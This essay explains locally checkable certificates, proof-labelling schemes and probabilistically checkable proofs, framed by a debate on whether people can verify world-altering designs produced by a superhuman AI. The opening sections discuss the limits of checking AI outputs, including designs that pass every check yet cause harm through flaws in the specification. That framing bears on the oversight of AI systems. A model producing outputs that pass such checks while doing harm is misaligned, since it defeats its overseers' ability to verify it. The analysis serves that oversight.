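# Locally Checkable Certificates and the Verification of World-Altering Designs

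## The claim that no world-changing AI output can be checked, and the reply from certificates

A locally checkable certificate is extra information that comes with an object and lets someone confirm a property of the whole object through many small tests. Each test reads only a little of the object and a little of the certificate. The idea comes from theoretical computer science. Researchers in distributed computing use it to let machines in a network detect faults, and complexity theorists use it to check very long proofs by reading a few symbols. A related technique, proof-carrying code, lets a computer safely run a program from an untrusted source.

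Certificates bear on a dispute about advanced AI because they offer a way to check something without understanding all of it. Suppose an AI far more capable than any person designed a technology that could change conditions across the world. Could people find out whether it was safe before they used it? Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that they could not. Paul Christiano, who also works on alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), disagreed within weeks in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022).

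### One small network

A network is connected if some route leads from any node to any other. By a classical theorem, a walker can travel along every link of a connected network exactly once and finish where she began if every node has an even number of links. A small computer at each node can check this condition by examining only that node and its immediate neighbours. It counts the node's links, accepts if the count is even and rejects otherwise, and the network passes if no computer rejects. *Locally Checkable Proofs in Distributed Computing* (Göös and Suomela, 2016) opens with this test and applies it only to networks already known to be connected.

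That restriction matters because the computers can all accept an arrangement that has no tour. Twelve nodes in a single ring have an obvious tour. If the nodes form two separate rings of six, no tour exists, yet every node still has two links and every computer still accepts. Counting links is a local check, a test that reads only a small, bounded part of the object and its certificate, if it has one. Connectedness is a global property, which in general nobody can determine from any small part of the object.

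A certificate can reveal that a network is disconnected when link counts cannot. Suppose everyone agrees beforehand that the network contains exactly one landmark node. A prover, who can see the whole network, writes on each node its distance from the landmark, counted in links. The landmark's computer checks that its number is 0. Every other computer checks that its number is a positive whole number and that some neighbour's number is exactly one lower. In a connected network, the true distances pass. In the two-ring network, one ring has no landmark. Whatever numbers the prover writes there, a node with the smallest number has no neighbour with a lower one, so it rejects. Feuilloley (2019), in *Introduction to local certification*, uses distance labels in much the same way to tell a path from a cycle.

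The small computers together make up the verifier, the simpler procedure that checks what the prover supplies. A scheme of this kind has to meet two conditions:

- Completeness: if the property holds, some certificate exists that every node accepts.
- Soundness: if the property fails, then whatever the certificate, at least one node rejects.

(Some schemes relax soundness and allow a small probability of error.)

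Soundness covers every possible certificate, so it holds no matter who the prover is. Feuilloley's prover has unlimited computing power and tries to make the nodes accept whether or not the claim is true. *Locally Checkable Proofs* (Göös and Suomela, 2011), the earlier conference version of their paper, contrasts such certificates with "advice", labels that the nodes take on trust. Advice works only in a friendly environment without faults, whereas even an adversary cannot fool a local verifier. The theory therefore already covers a prover that is both brilliant and hostile, which is the main reason to think it might be useful when the prover is an AI.

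Without the agreement about the landmark, though, no certificate for connectedness works at any size. If two connected networks, each with a certificate that all its nodes accept, are laid side by side and treated as one, no node's surroundings change. Every node still accepts, even though the combined network is disconnected. Göös and Suomela's 2011 catalogue of certificate sizes accordingly has a dash beside "connected graph" for networks in general. Something outside the checks has to rule out the second network. The trusted base is everything that must be right for a passed check to establish its claim. Even in this toy example, it consists of honest, working computers at every node and the promise of a single landmark.

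### Yudkowsky's argument

A pivotal act is an action large enough to end the period in which someone could build an AI that destroys the world. Yudkowsky's usual example is burning all GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI systems. He offers it as a mild overestimate of how powerful a pivotal act must be, and does not advocate it.

Yudkowsky writes that he would accept a powerful AI that carries out a pivotal task with less than a fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people. He also says that none of the difficulties on his list is impossible in principle, and that people would probably solve them with a hundred years and unlimited retries. He worries about the first critical try, because if a failed attempt kills everyone, nobody can learn from it. Any checking therefore has to happen before the attempt.

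Items 28 to 30 of the essay then argue that checking beforehand will not work. The AI is smarter than its operators in the domain where they use it. It searches options that they do not, and they cannot trace all the consequences of its outputs in their heads. Those outputs take effect only through the outside world, which is vast and which people only partly understand, so inspecting an output does not settle whether its effects will be good. An act that people cannot do right now must also exploit something the AI has worked out and they have not, at the least that a certain sequence of actions leads to the world they want. People who lacked that knowledge will not be competent to work out everything else the sequence does.

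He concludes that there is no pivotal output that people can check and that becomes safe to use once checked. He adds that an AI whose plans you could fully understand before it acted would be much weaker than humans in that domain.

Laid out in steps, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. People cannot carry out the pivotal act today, or they would not need the AI.
2. So the AI's plan depends on at least one fact about the world that they do not know.
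3. To check a plan is to work out all its results from what one knows.
4. So people cannot check the plan.

Yudkowsky illustrates step 2 with an analogy he uses when discussing attempts to confine an AI. Someone from the thirteenth century who is shown the correct design of an air conditioner still will not understand why the air comes out cold, because the design exploits regularities of nature they have never heard of.

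Steps 1 and 2 seem hard to deny if we accept Yudkowsky's definition of a pivotal act, but Christiano doubts that definition. He thinks aligned AI could reduce the danger through many contributions, such as advancing alignment research and demonstrating risks convincingly, none of which has to be pivotal on its own. If he is right, people could get a good deal of safety from outputs that are more modest and easier to check than those Yudkowsky has in mind. Critics who accept Yudkowsky's definition can best challenge the argument at step 3.

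### Verification is easier than generation

The usual reply is that checking a solution takes less work than finding it. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives the standard illustration. If someone multiplies two thousand-digit primes and shares only the product, recovering the primes is practically impossible, yet anyone who is given them can confirm them in a split second. This is a small counterexample to the reasoning from step 2 to step 4, because it shows that people can check an answer they did not know and could not have found.

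Christiano makes the broader empirical claim that verification is much easier than generation in virtually every domain of research and development. He says Yudkowsky's position on checking fits badly with this experience, and calls it "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". He says this in a list of disagreements that he describes as mostly stated without argument, so it rests mainly on his judgement as an experienced researcher. The alignment researcher Jan Leike gives a concrete case in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. People are poor at finding all the bugs in a piece of software, but if a language model points to a suspect line and names an input that triggers the fault, they can decide much more easily whether the bug is real.

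In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth's best guess is that his picture of AI differs from Christiano's because they disagree about how easy verification is. He reports that when he adopts Christiano's view on this one point, most of his other conclusions move toward Christiano's too.

For computer programs, part of the slogan is a theorem. In *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato show that discovering true assertions about a program is harder, in a precise sense, than checking assertions that somebody else supplies. Rice's theorem says that no general method can decide any non-trivial question about what programs compute. The paper proves a version of this theorem for both tasks, so checking is not easy in every case.

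However, checking an answer is not always easier than producing one. Factoring is a favourable example because people chose it for being easy to check. Anyone can write a program that halts, for example, but no method can decide, for every program, whether it halts.

But a verifier can require a certificate for each program and reject any program that lacks one. A complete record of a program's run certifies that it halts, provided that each line follows from the previous one by one step of the machine and the last line is a halt. Each check is small, although the record may be very long. The claim that a program never halts is harder to certify. No scheme that a computer can carry out is both sound and complete for it, so any sound scheme will leave some programs that run forever without a certificate. Safety claims often have this second form ("the system never enters a dangerous state").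 The verifier can still keep soundness, give up completeness, and ask the builder for a design whose safety has a certificate. She will reject some safe designs, but that seems reasonable for a single act with the world at stake.

This leads to the stronger form of the reply, in which the checker need not understand the object at all. No computer in the ring of twelve has information about how many nodes there are or what shape they form. Each compares two or three numbers, and together these checks establish a fact about the whole. If an AI's design came with a certificate of this kind, its operators would not have to work out all the results of the design from their own knowledge, as step 3 requires. They would have to understand one short argument showing that, however strange the design is, passing the small checks implies the global claim. In the ring's case, this is the argument about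 the smallest number.

Nothing so far shows that physical designs can carry such certificates. A verifier can write down a network, a product of primes or a program completely in symbols, but not a machine at work in the atmosphere. Yudkowsky's side has also challenged others to name one act that is both strong enough and checkable. Arbital's *Pivotal act* warns against stretching the term to cover lesser achievements, and its examples of these include an oracle that outputs only machine-checkable proofs.

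### Finding, checking and stating

People on both sides tend to confuse the questions of how a design is found, how it is checked, and whether the checked statement is the one that matters. Answering one of these questions may not answer the others.

Local search looks for a design by starting with one candidate and repeatedly making small changes that improve it. Whether this works has little to do with whether local checks can confirm the result. Suppose each node in a network needs one of three colours, with no link joining two nodes of the same colour. Checking a colouring only requires each node to compare its colour with its neighbours'. Finding one can be extremely hard, and a search that recolours one node at a time may get stuck with a few clashes that no single change can fix. Feuilloley remarks that the theory of constructing solutions and the theory of deciding whether they are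 correct have, as far as is known, little in common. Yudkowsky's claim that a powerful AI searches where people do not is about how it finds its plans, and a verifier with a sound certificate does not need to retrace that search.

Checkability depends on the property as well as the object. In the two rings of six, checking evenness requires no certificate, while checking connectedness requires one plus a promise about landmarks. So it makes little sense to ask whether a design "is checkable" without saying which claim about it we want to check.

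That claim is the specification, the exact statement that the certificate is meant to establish, and the certificate does not help us tell whether it is the right statement to check. *W13 Review*, a set of University of Waterloo course slides, states, "You can only verify what you have specified." In the example of the two rings, if the verifier tests only whether every node has an even number of links, every computer correctly accepts, but the walker still has no tour.

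Yudkowsky's remark about a world that people do not fully know seems most important here. The operators of a world-altering design want a statement about the world, such as "using this will not kill large numbers of people", but a certificate establishes a statement about a model, the mathematical description of the design and its surroundings. If the model omits some regularity of nature, the design can pass every check and still do harm. Yudkowsky's thirteenth-century reader might have managed to check the air conditioner. Small experiments on compressing a gas, letting it cool and then letting it expand would have confirmed, step by step, that the air comes out cold, without a theory of heat. None of those experiments would have revealed that the chlorofluorocarbons in many twentieth-century machines would damage the ozone layer.

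## Network labels that let neighbours check a global property

The distance labels revealed the second ring only because everyone had agreed beforehand that there was exactly one landmark. A slightly longer label makes that agreement unnecessary. This longer label is the standard example of a proof-labelling scheme. According to Feuilloley, Amos Korman, Shay Kutten and David Peleg more or less founded the study of local certificates with proof-labelling schemes.

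As with the landmark, a prover who sees the whole network labels every node, and the network fails if any node rejects. Each node reads its own label and identifier (a number that no other node has), any input it holds, and its neighbours' labels. Göös and Suomela use a version that lets a node read everything within a certain number of links, called the radius, including other nodes' identifiers and the links between them. The radius must stay the same however large the network grows.

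The rule about single rejections comes from fault tolerance. Researchers wanted networks that could recover from any fault without outside help. After such a network settles into a correct state, each machine keeps checking its neighbours' labels. A machine that finds a mismatch can start a repair without first collecting the other machines' verdicts.

Nodes can check some properties without labels, by looking a fixed distance around them. In the 1990s Moni Naor and Larry Stockmeyer studied problems whose solutions can be checked this way, such as colouring a network so that neighbours have different colours. *A Hierarchy of Local Decision* (Feuilloley, Fraigniaud and Hirvonen, 2016) cites their result that no algorithm can tell, for every such problem, whether the nodes can also find a solution by looking only a fixed distance.

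### A spanning tree on six nodes

A spanning tree is a set of links that joins all the nodes without forming a loop. Suppose a network has six nodes, A to F, and seven links: A–B, A–C, B–D, C–D, C–E, D–F and E–F. Each node except A has one neighbour as its parent. The prover claims that the links from nodes to their parents form a spanning tree with A as its root, so following parents from any node leads to A. To support this claim, the prover gives each node the root's name and the node's distance from the root along the tree.

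| Node | Root | Parent | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | none | 0 |
| B | A | A | 1 |
| C | A | A | 1 |
| D | A | B | 2 |
| E | A | C | 2 |
| F | A | D | 3 |

Each node makes these checks:

1. Its root entry is the same as that of every neighbour, whether or not the link between them belongs to the tree.
2. If its distance is 0, the root entry is its own identifier and it has no parent.
3. If its distance is more than 0, its parent is one of its neighbours, and the parent's distance is exactly one less than its own.

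For example, F reads the labels of D and E. Both have A as the root. F's parent, D, has distance 2, one less than F's distance of 3, so F accepts. The other five nodes also accept.

Now suppose the parent choices contain a loop: C picks D, D picks F, F picks E, and E picks C. Check 3 requires the distance to fall by one at each step from a node to its parent. Four steps lead from C back to C, so C's distance would have to be four less than itself. This is impossible, so some node in the loop rejects whatever numbers the prover writes. A cheating prover can limit the rejections to one node by writing 4 on C, 3 on D, 2 on F and 1 on E. Then E rejects because its parent, C, has distance 4 instead of 0, and the other five nodes accept.

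The prover might instead try to pass off two trees as one, with A as the root of A, B and C, and F as the root of D, E and F. By check 2, A's root entry must be A and F's must be F. The network is connected, so some route leads from A to F. The root entry must change between two neighbours on that route, and both of them reject. If the prover writes A in F's root entry instead, F rejects because A is not F's identifier. Leaving out the root also fails, as it did for the ring without a landmark. So if every node accepts, there is exactly one root, and from any other node the distances decrease along a path to it.

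This argument still assumes that the network is connected and that no two nodes share an identifier. If A and F had the same identifier, both could act as roots and no node would find a mismatch. Korman, Kutten and Peleg showed that, without identifiers, no labels can certify that a marked set of links is a spanning tree. *On the Power of Alternating Local Certification with Constant-Size Certificates* (Montealegre, Ríos-Wilson and colleagues, 2026) cites this result as a reason why very short labels are hard to get.

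The label is short. If the identifiers run from 1 to 63, and 0 stands for "no parent", the root and the parent take six bits each and the distance takes three, for a total of fifteen bits per node. For a million nodes with identifiers up to a trillion, the label takes 40 + 40 + 20 = 100 bits. If the range of identifiers grows with the square of n, the number of nodes, each doubling of the network adds about five bits, so the label's length grows in proportion to log n.

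Once the nodes have a tree they can rely on, they can use it to compute totals. Each label also holds the number of nodes in that node's branch, including the node itself: 1 at E and F, 2 at C and D, 3 at B, and 6 at A. Each node checks that its number is one more than the sum of its children's numbers, so the root's number is the size of the whole network. Feuilloley, Fraigniaud and Hirvonen use the same method to certify the sum, minimum or maximum of quantities that the nodes can compute for themselves. The prover can also use a tree to show that something exists somewhere in the network, by rooting the tree at that location and having the root confirm that the thing is there.

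### Which properties need long labels

Göös and Suomela sorted properties by how many bits per node the best possible scheme needs. Many classical properties need either no bits, a constant number, order log n, or a power of n.

| Bits per node | Property of a connected network | What the prover writes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Every node has an even number of links | Nothing |
| 1 | Two colours are enough to make all neighbours differ | Each node's colour |
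| Order log n | The marked links form a spanning tree | The root and the distances |
| Order log n | Two colours are not enough | A tree rooted on a loop of odd length, and a count around the loop |
| At least order n²/log n | Three colours are not enough | The whole map |
| Order n² | The network is symmetric | The whole map |

(A network is symmetric here if somebody could rearrange its nodes, moving at least one, and leave the pattern of links unchanged.)

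A prover can certify any property of a connected network by giving every node the same map, a complete list of the nodes and links. Each node checks that its neighbours have the same map and that the map shows its own links correctly. If every node's checks pass, the map is right, and each node can work out from it alone whether the property holds.

This shows that every such property has a local certificate, but the certificate may be of little use. For a million nodes, every node has to store a map of about 500 billion bits, or some 60 gigabytes. Each node also has to solve the entire problem itself, which certificates were meant to avoid. Göös and Suomela put no limit on the nodes' computing power, so "local" in their theory refers only to how far a node looks, and checking a certificate may still take a lot of computation.

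Graph colouring shows why some properties need much larger labels than others. The prover can show that three colours are enough by labelling each node with its colour, which takes two bits. To prove that three colours are not enough, the prover has to rule out every possible colouring, and no scheme does this with labels much smaller than a map of the whole network. Safety claims are often claims that something never happens, so they also require ruling out every possibility.

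Some claims of this form, however, need only short labels. Suppose the nodes of a two-colourable network have paired up with neighbours, each node in at most one pair, and the claim is that no other arrangement would produce more pairs. One bit per node is enough to verify this without searching through all the arrangements. The prover marks some of the nodes so that every link has a marked node on at least one end, every pair contains exactly one marked node, and no unpaired node is marked. There are then as many marked nodes as pairs. Any other arrangement would also need a different marked node for each of its pairs, so it cannot have more pairs than this one. A theorem of König guarantees that such a marking exists whenever the number of pairs is the largest possible. The certificate is short because the theorem turns "nothing better exists" into something the prover can display. No comparable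 theorem is available for three-colouring, and the lower bound rules one out for labels this short.

### Cutting and pasting

Göös and Suomela prove such lower bounds by cutting up valid networks and pasting the pieces together into an invalid one.

The argument is easier to follow for symmetry. Two copies of an asymmetric network X, joined by a long path, form a symmetric network because the two ends can be swapped. The same is true of any other asymmetric network Y of the same size. There are so many asymmetric networks with k nodes that identifying one takes order k² bits. If the labels in the middle of the path hold fewer bits than that, some pair of different networks X and Y must have identical labels there. The half containing X can then be joined to the half containing Y. Every node reads exactly what it would have read in one of the two symmetric networks, so every node accepts.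 But the new network is not symmetric, because X and Y are different.

The proof of the bound for spanning trees and leaders uses rings. Suppose a scheme lets nodes check that exactly one of them is marked as leader, using labels much shorter than log n. Göös and Suomela build many valid rings, each with one leader, by combining any of n left halves with any of n right halves. No two of these halves share an identifier. With such short labels, fewer than the cube root of n label patterns can occur around the point where the halves meet, so a great many of the n² rings must share one pattern. By a theorem of Bondy and Simonovits, two left halves, L1 and L2, and two right halves, R1 and R2, must then give the same pattern in all four combinations.

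Suppose we cut open the rings L1–R1 and L2–R2 and join them into one large ring by connecting R1 to L2 and R2 to L1. Nodes near the join between R1 and L2 read what they would read in the valid ring L2–R1, and nodes near the join between R2 and L1 read what they would read in the valid ring L1–R2. So all the nodes accept a ring with two leaders, and the scheme is unsound.

The bounds in both arguments come from how much information the labels can hold, so neither faster computers at the nodes nor a more intelligent prover would allow shorter labels.

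### Adding a disprover

Feuilloley, Fraigniaud and Hirvonen found that some of the longest labels become much shorter if the prover has an opponent, called a disprover, who tries to make the nodes reject. The two take turns writing a label of order log n on every node, and the nodes then check their surroundings as before.

Montealegre and colleagues illustrate the idea with the claim that three colours are not enough to colour a network so that linked nodes always differ. The disprover moves first and proposes a three-colouring. If the claim is true, some two linked nodes must share a colour, and the prover answers with a spanning tree rooted at one of them. The root confirms the clash. If the claim is false, the disprover can propose a colouring with no clash, which leaves the prover no valid root for a tree.

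Symmetry takes one more move:

1. The prover writes on each node the identifier of the node whose place it would take.
2. The disprover alleges a flaw. Perhaps two nodes would move to the same place, or two linked nodes would move to places with no link between them. At most four nodes are needed to exhibit a flaw of this kind, and the disprover certifies it with a spanning tree rooted at each of them.
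3. The prover roots a tree at some node where the disprover's certificate fails its own checks.

If the symmetry is real, the disprover's allegation is false, so its certificate must fail somewhere and the prover can point to the place. If the network has no symmetry, the disprover can allege a real flaw with a valid certificate, and the prover has no failure to point to. For a million nodes, labels of a few hundred bits replace the 60-gigabyte map.

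However, soundness now depends on the disprover. If a three-colouring exists and the disprover fails to find it, the prover will point to a clash in whatever colouring it proposes, and every node will accept the false claim that none exists. The nodes therefore need a disprover that can find a colouring whenever one exists, which is notoriously hard, whereas an ordinary certificate protects them from any prover without a disprover. Feuilloley, Fraigniaud and Hirvonen show by a counting argument that, even with a disprover, some properties a computer can decide have no scheme with labels of order log n, however many turns the two players take.

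### Leaders, parity and connectivity

Researchers have recently asked which properties really need log n bits, and the answers are hard to guess from how simple a property sounds.

The proof about leaders used rings, in which some nodes are very far apart. Feuilloley, Sedláček and Slávik's *Proving there is a leader without naming it* (2025) shows that certifying a single leader still requires labels of order log n when no two nodes are more than some fixed number of links apart. Other restrictions on the network allow smaller labels. In a tree, a constant number of bits is enough, because each node needs only its distance to the leader modulo 3 (the remainder after division by 3) to tell which way the leader lies. If every node has enough neighbours, labels of order log log n are enough, because the prover can cut an identifier into small pieces and spread them over a node's neighbours.

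Certifying that a network has an odd number of nodes takes order log n bits, even in a ring. Bousquet, Feuilloley, Valenzuela and Zeitoun (2026) showed that certifying an even number takes only three bits in any network, provided that the nodes have identifiers and can read two links away. Two of the bits give a node's distance to a root, modulo 3. The node's parent is the neighbour with the smallest identifier among those one step closer to the root, so the label doesn't need to record it. The third bit records whether the number of nodes in the node's branch is odd or even.

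With labels this short, a cheating prover can make the parent links form a loop, which the full spanning-tree label was designed to prevent. The certificate still proves the claim, even though it doesn't prove that the links form a tree. Each node checks that its own parity bit equals one plus the sum of its children's bits, modulo 2. Adding these equations over a loop and all its attached branches counts every node's bit twice, once as its own and once as a child's, so the bits cancel and the number of nodes must be even.

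*Tight Bounds for Anonymous Parity Certification* (Montealegre and Valenzuela, 2026) uses similar bookkeeping for nodes that have no identifiers and can read only their neighbours' labels. The labels describe amounts, some of them fractions, that neighbours send each other, and each node checks that the total it sends minus the total it receives is an odd whole number. These differences add up to zero over the whole network, because every amount sent is also received. An odd number of odd numbers cannot add up to zero, so the number of nodes must be even. The scheme takes order log log n bits, and the paper proves that no scheme can do better under these conditions. Nobody has settled what happens if nodes have identifiers but read only their neighbours' labels, or lack identifiers but read labels two links away.

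Certifying that a ring is odd differs from certifying that it is even because two odd rings, cut and spliced together, make an even ring. A certificate for odd rings therefore has to prevent the splice. Splicing two even rings is harmless because the result is still even.

The same test works for connectivity, a property closer to what an engineer would want to certify. In *Local Certification of Vertex and Edge Connectivity*, Chang, Lee and Tsai (2026) study networks that stay connected after losing any k − 1 links. For any fixed k of 3 or more, the certificate takes order log n bits. For k = 2, a constant number of bits is enough if the number of links per node is bounded. Their splice takes two copies of a well-connected network, removes one link from each and joins the copies with two new links. Cutting the new links separates the copies, so the spliced network does not have the property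 for k = 3, but it can still have it for k = 2.

Resistance to losing nodes seems harder to certify. For k = 4, Chang and colleagues have a scheme whose labels grow roughly as the square root of n, and it extends to larger k if a conjecture of Itai and Zehavi is true. Their lower bound is only of order log n, so much shorter labels may be possible.

These results suggest that a global property still needs relatively large labels when pieces of valid networks can be joined into an invalid one without any node's check failing. "Exactly one leader" and "an odd number of nodes" are both examples. But even in a network of a million nodes, a hundred bits per node is little, and among the properties here, only symmetry and the absence of a three-colouring are known to need labels about as large as a map of the whole network.

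### What the scheme asks of the prover and the nodes

Whoever filled in the labels for the six nodes needed to know the whole tree. This requirement seems mild when the prover is also the designer and already has the complete design. A network that builds its own tree can sometimes do without an outside prover. Feuilloley describes a technique in which each node's label records that node's part in the computation, including every message it sent or received, and neighbours check that their records match. The labels tend to be longer than necessary, and the technique helps only if the nodes can find the solution themselves.

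Every node also has to run its check. In the loop with distances 4, 3, 2 and 1, only E rejected. If E's computer is broken or an attacker controls it, the network passes even though four of its nodes have no route to the root through their parents. Checking a random sample of nodes is unreliable, because if only one node in a million rejects, a sample of a hundred will include it about once in ten thousand tries. Probabilistically checkable proofs avoid this problem by encoding the proof so that any error shows up in many places.

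Damaged labels can cause the opposite problem, making a valid network fail the check. Garncarek, Jurdziński and colleagues (2026) study this in *Distributed Local Verification using Proofs with(out) Errors*, where an adversary can change up to i labels in each node's neighbourhood after an honest prover has written them. Reading labels only i links away is not enough for the nodes to cope with these changes, but reading up to 2i + 1 links away is, at least for the three properties the paper covers, one of which is two-colourability.

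That repair addresses what the prover wrote, but it does not help a node that misreads its surroundings. The definition of a local verifier assumes that each node has correct information about the nodes and links around it. In the earlier example, the prover passed off two trees, with roots A and F, as one. The links B–D, C–D and C–E connect the two trees. If the nodes fail to detect these three links, none of them finds a conflicting root entry, and all six accept. A longer label would not fix this, because the prover writes the labels and the nodes' only independent evidence about the shape of the network is what they can detect for themselves.

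## Probabilistically checkable proofs

Checking a random sample of nodes was unreliable for network labels, but a probabilistically checkable proof (PCP) is written in a format that makes a small random sample enough. The verifier reads a few randomly selected bits of the proof, then accepts or rejects. If the claim is false, every possible proof contains contradictions in so many places that a few bits will probably expose one.

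The idea applies to every claim in NP. These claims have ordinary proofs of polynomial length (at most some fixed power of n, the length of the claim) that a computer can check in polynomial time. For example, a colouring proves the claim "Three colours are enough for this network". The PCP theorem, which Arora, Safra and others proved in the 1990s, states that every such claim also has a polynomial-length proof that a verifier can check with O(log n) coin tosses while reading only O(1) bits, a number that does not depend on the claim's length. In symbols, NP = PCP[O(log n), O(1)]. Completeness is the same as for network labels, but soundness is now probabilistic. *Logical strength of complexity theory and a formalization of the PCP theorem* (2014) states that the verifier accepts a false claim with probability at most 1/2, whatever the proof.

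The proof can be short because the verifier tosses few coins. *Some Applications of Coding Theory in Computational Complexity* points out that a verifier that tosses r coins and reads q bits can reach at most 2^(r+q) places in the proof, so the proof need not be longer than that. When r is of order log n and q is constant, this bound is polynomial in n.

The verifier can reduce the error of 1/2 by repeating the check with fresh coins. A false claim survives k checks with probability at most 1/2^k, which is less than one in a million for k = 20 and less than one in 10^30 for k = 100. The verifier reads kq bits in total, however long the proof is. The bound holds against any prover who finishes the proof before the verifier tosses the coins, but a prover who knew the coins in advance could make just the selected bits agree.

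The PCP theorem makes a proof quicker to check, but someone must still supply the proof. Nobody knows a general way to write polynomial-length proofs of claims like "three colours are not enough", and the theorem does not provide one.

### One wrong line

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is roughly 17 million lines of Lean, a language for formal proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks the logic for gaps.

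The kernel must check every line, because one false step is enough to prove anything, including that 0 = 1, and a dishonest prover can make every other line correct. A random sample of 100 lines out of 17 million would include a single bad line only about once in 170,000 tries. A PCP prover has to rewrite the proof in an error-correcting code, which adds redundancy so that the encodings of any two different messages differ in many places. A prover who falsifies one step must then change the encoding almost everywhere, and a table that mixes the true and false encodings no longer looks like a codeword.

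### Checking a system of equations with twelve bits

The simplest PCP shows how this works. Take three unknowns that can each be 0 or 1, with arithmetic modulo 2, so that 1 + 1 = 0:

- u₁u₂ + u₃ = 1
- u₁u₃ + u₂ = 1
- u₂u₃ + u₁ = 1
- u₁ + u₂ + u₃ = 0

One solution is 101, meaning u₁ = 1, u₂ = 0 and u₃ = 1. If we change the last right-hand side to 1, the system has no solution, although 101 still satisfies the first three equations.

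Systems like this can express every claim in NP. *Limits of Approximation Algorithms* (2010) states the PCP theorem for the question of whether some input makes a given circuit output 1. Each gate translates into an equation. An AND gate with inputs a and b and output c becomes ab + c = 0, and a NOT gate with input a and output c becomes a + c = 1.

The ordinary proof is the solution itself. The prover instead writes its Hadamard encoding, a table f with one entry for every possible selection x of the unknowns. The entry f(x) is the sum of the selected unknowns, so for n unknowns the table has 2^n entries. Here are the tables for 101 and for 100, which differ only in the last unknown:

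| Selection x | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding of 101 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Encoding of 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Four of the eight entries differ. The encodings of any two different strings of equal length differ in exactly half their entries, because the strings disagree on at least one unknown. Adding that unknown to a selection changes one string's sum but not the other's. So for each pair of selections that differ only in this unknown, the encodings agree on one selection and disagree on the other.

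The prover also writes a second table, g, which encodes the products uᵢuⱼ in the same way. Three unknowns have nine such products, so g has 2^9 = 512 entries. The verifier then makes three kinds of check.

The verifier tests linearity by picking two random selections x and y and checking whether f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y), where x + y adds the two position by position modulo 2. Every true encoding passes. If the prover alters one of the eight entries in the table for 101, other than the entry for 000, 18 of the 64 possible pairs (28 percent) fail.

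In general, a table that differs from every encoding in at least a fraction δ of its entries fails the test with probability at least δ. For each string a, let F(a) be the fraction of entries where the table agrees with the encoding of a, minus the fraction where it disagrees. Any two different encodings agree in exactly half their entries, so they behave like perpendicular axes, and by Pythagoras's theorem the squares of all the F(a) add up to 1. A short calculation shows that the test passes with probability ½ + ½ΣF(a)³. Because the squares add up to 1, the sum of the cubes is at most the largest F(a), which is at most 1 − 2δ. The test therefore passes with probability at most 1 − δ.

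The verifier does the same with g. A table that usually passes may still have a few wrong entries, and the prover might have placed them where the verifier wants to look. To read entry x, the verifier therefore picks a random r and adds f(r) and f(x + r). Each of these entries is at a random position, so the sum is correct with probability at least 1 − 2δ.

**Consistency.** The nine numbers encoded in g might not be the products of the unknowns in f, so she picks random x and y and tests whether f(x) times f(y) equals the entry of g that selects uᵢuⱼ exactly when x selects uᵢ and y selects uⱼ. If the tables do not match, the test fails at least a quarter of the time.

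Each equation is a sum of products (uᵢ is the same as uᵢuᵢ), so she can test it by reading one entry of g. Testing one equation at random would probably miss a single failing one, so she instead tosses a coin for each equation, adds up those that come up heads, and tests the total. If even one equation out of a million fails, the total is wrong half the time, because including or leaving out that equation changes whether the total holds.

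The verifier reads twelve bits in total: three for linearity in each table, four for consistency and two for the equations. If the system has no solution, she rejects with probability at least 1/20. If either table differs from every encoding in more than 1/20 of its entries, the linearity test fails at least 1/20 of the time. Otherwise, a consistency check that would fail at least 1/4 of the time on correct entries reads a wrong entry at most 4/20 of the time, so it still fails with probability at least 1/4 − 1/5 = 1/20. The equation check has a higher chance of catching an error. Fourteen runs, or 168 bits, bring the error probability below 1/2 for a system of any size.

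The proof is absurdly long, though. It has 2^n + 2^(n²) bits:

| Unknowns | Bits in the proof |
|---|---|
| 3 | 520 |
| 5 | 33.6 million |
| 10 | About 10^30 |
| 17 | About 10^87 |

The last figure is larger than the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe.

### Making the proof shorter

The first proofs of the PCP theorem replace the Hadamard table with polynomials of low degree. Suppose the solution has a million bits. The prover arranges them in a cube with 100 bits along each side and finds a polynomial in three variables, of degree at most 99 in each, that equals the corresponding bit at each of the million points. She then lists the polynomial's values over a larger cube with 601 points along each side, computing modulo the prime 601. Two different polynomials of total degree at most 297 agree on at most 297/601 of the points, so their tables differ in at least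 half their entries, as Hadamard tables do. This table has about 217 million entries, while the Hadamard table would have 2^1,000,000.

To test the table, the verifier can pick a random line through the cube. Along a line, a low-degree polynomial becomes a polynomial in one variable, which a few hundred values determine. That number grows with the size of the claim, so the number of reads is not yet constant. But "these values pass the test" is itself a small claim in NP, so the prover can supply a PCP for it, and then another for the check of that PCP. After a couple of rounds, the remaining claim is small enough for the prover to use the Hadamard construction.

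Irit Dinur published a different proof in 2007. She starts with a list of m constraints on pairs of variables, where each variable takes one of a fixed number of values. If the claim is false, some constraint fails, but perhaps only one in m. *The Quantum PCP Conjecture* (2013) explains how she raises this fraction in small steps. In each step she combines constraints into groups of t, so that a group fails if any member fails, and then restores the small size of the constraints without losing much of the gain. Using every possible group would increase the number of constraints from m to m^t, which is too many after a few steps, so Dinur uses only groups that lie along short walks through a well-connected network. The number of constraints then grows by a constant factor C per step, while the failing fraction at least doubles. A million constraints need about twenty steps. In general, the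 size grows by a factor of C^(log₂ m), which is a fixed power of m.

Published proofs of this kind can contain errors. *Zero Knowledge for Free up to Linear Query Bounds* (2026), a preprint that builds on Dinur's method, claims to correct six points in the printed version of her proof, including a step in two of the soundness arguments. The PCP theorem does not depend on these corrections, because the earlier proofs with polynomials are independent of Dinur's.

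### Long computations and encoded inputs

In the PCP theorem, the verifier reads only a few bits of the proof but still reads the whole claim, which may take too long for a long computation. Babai, Fortnow and colleagues (1991), in *Checking Computations in Polylogarithmic Time*, designed a checker whose running time grows only as a power of the logarithm of the computation's length. They envisioned a single reliable PC monitoring many supercomputers that run untrustworthy software on untested hardware. Users need to trust only the checker, which is small enough to build into hardware and examine separately.

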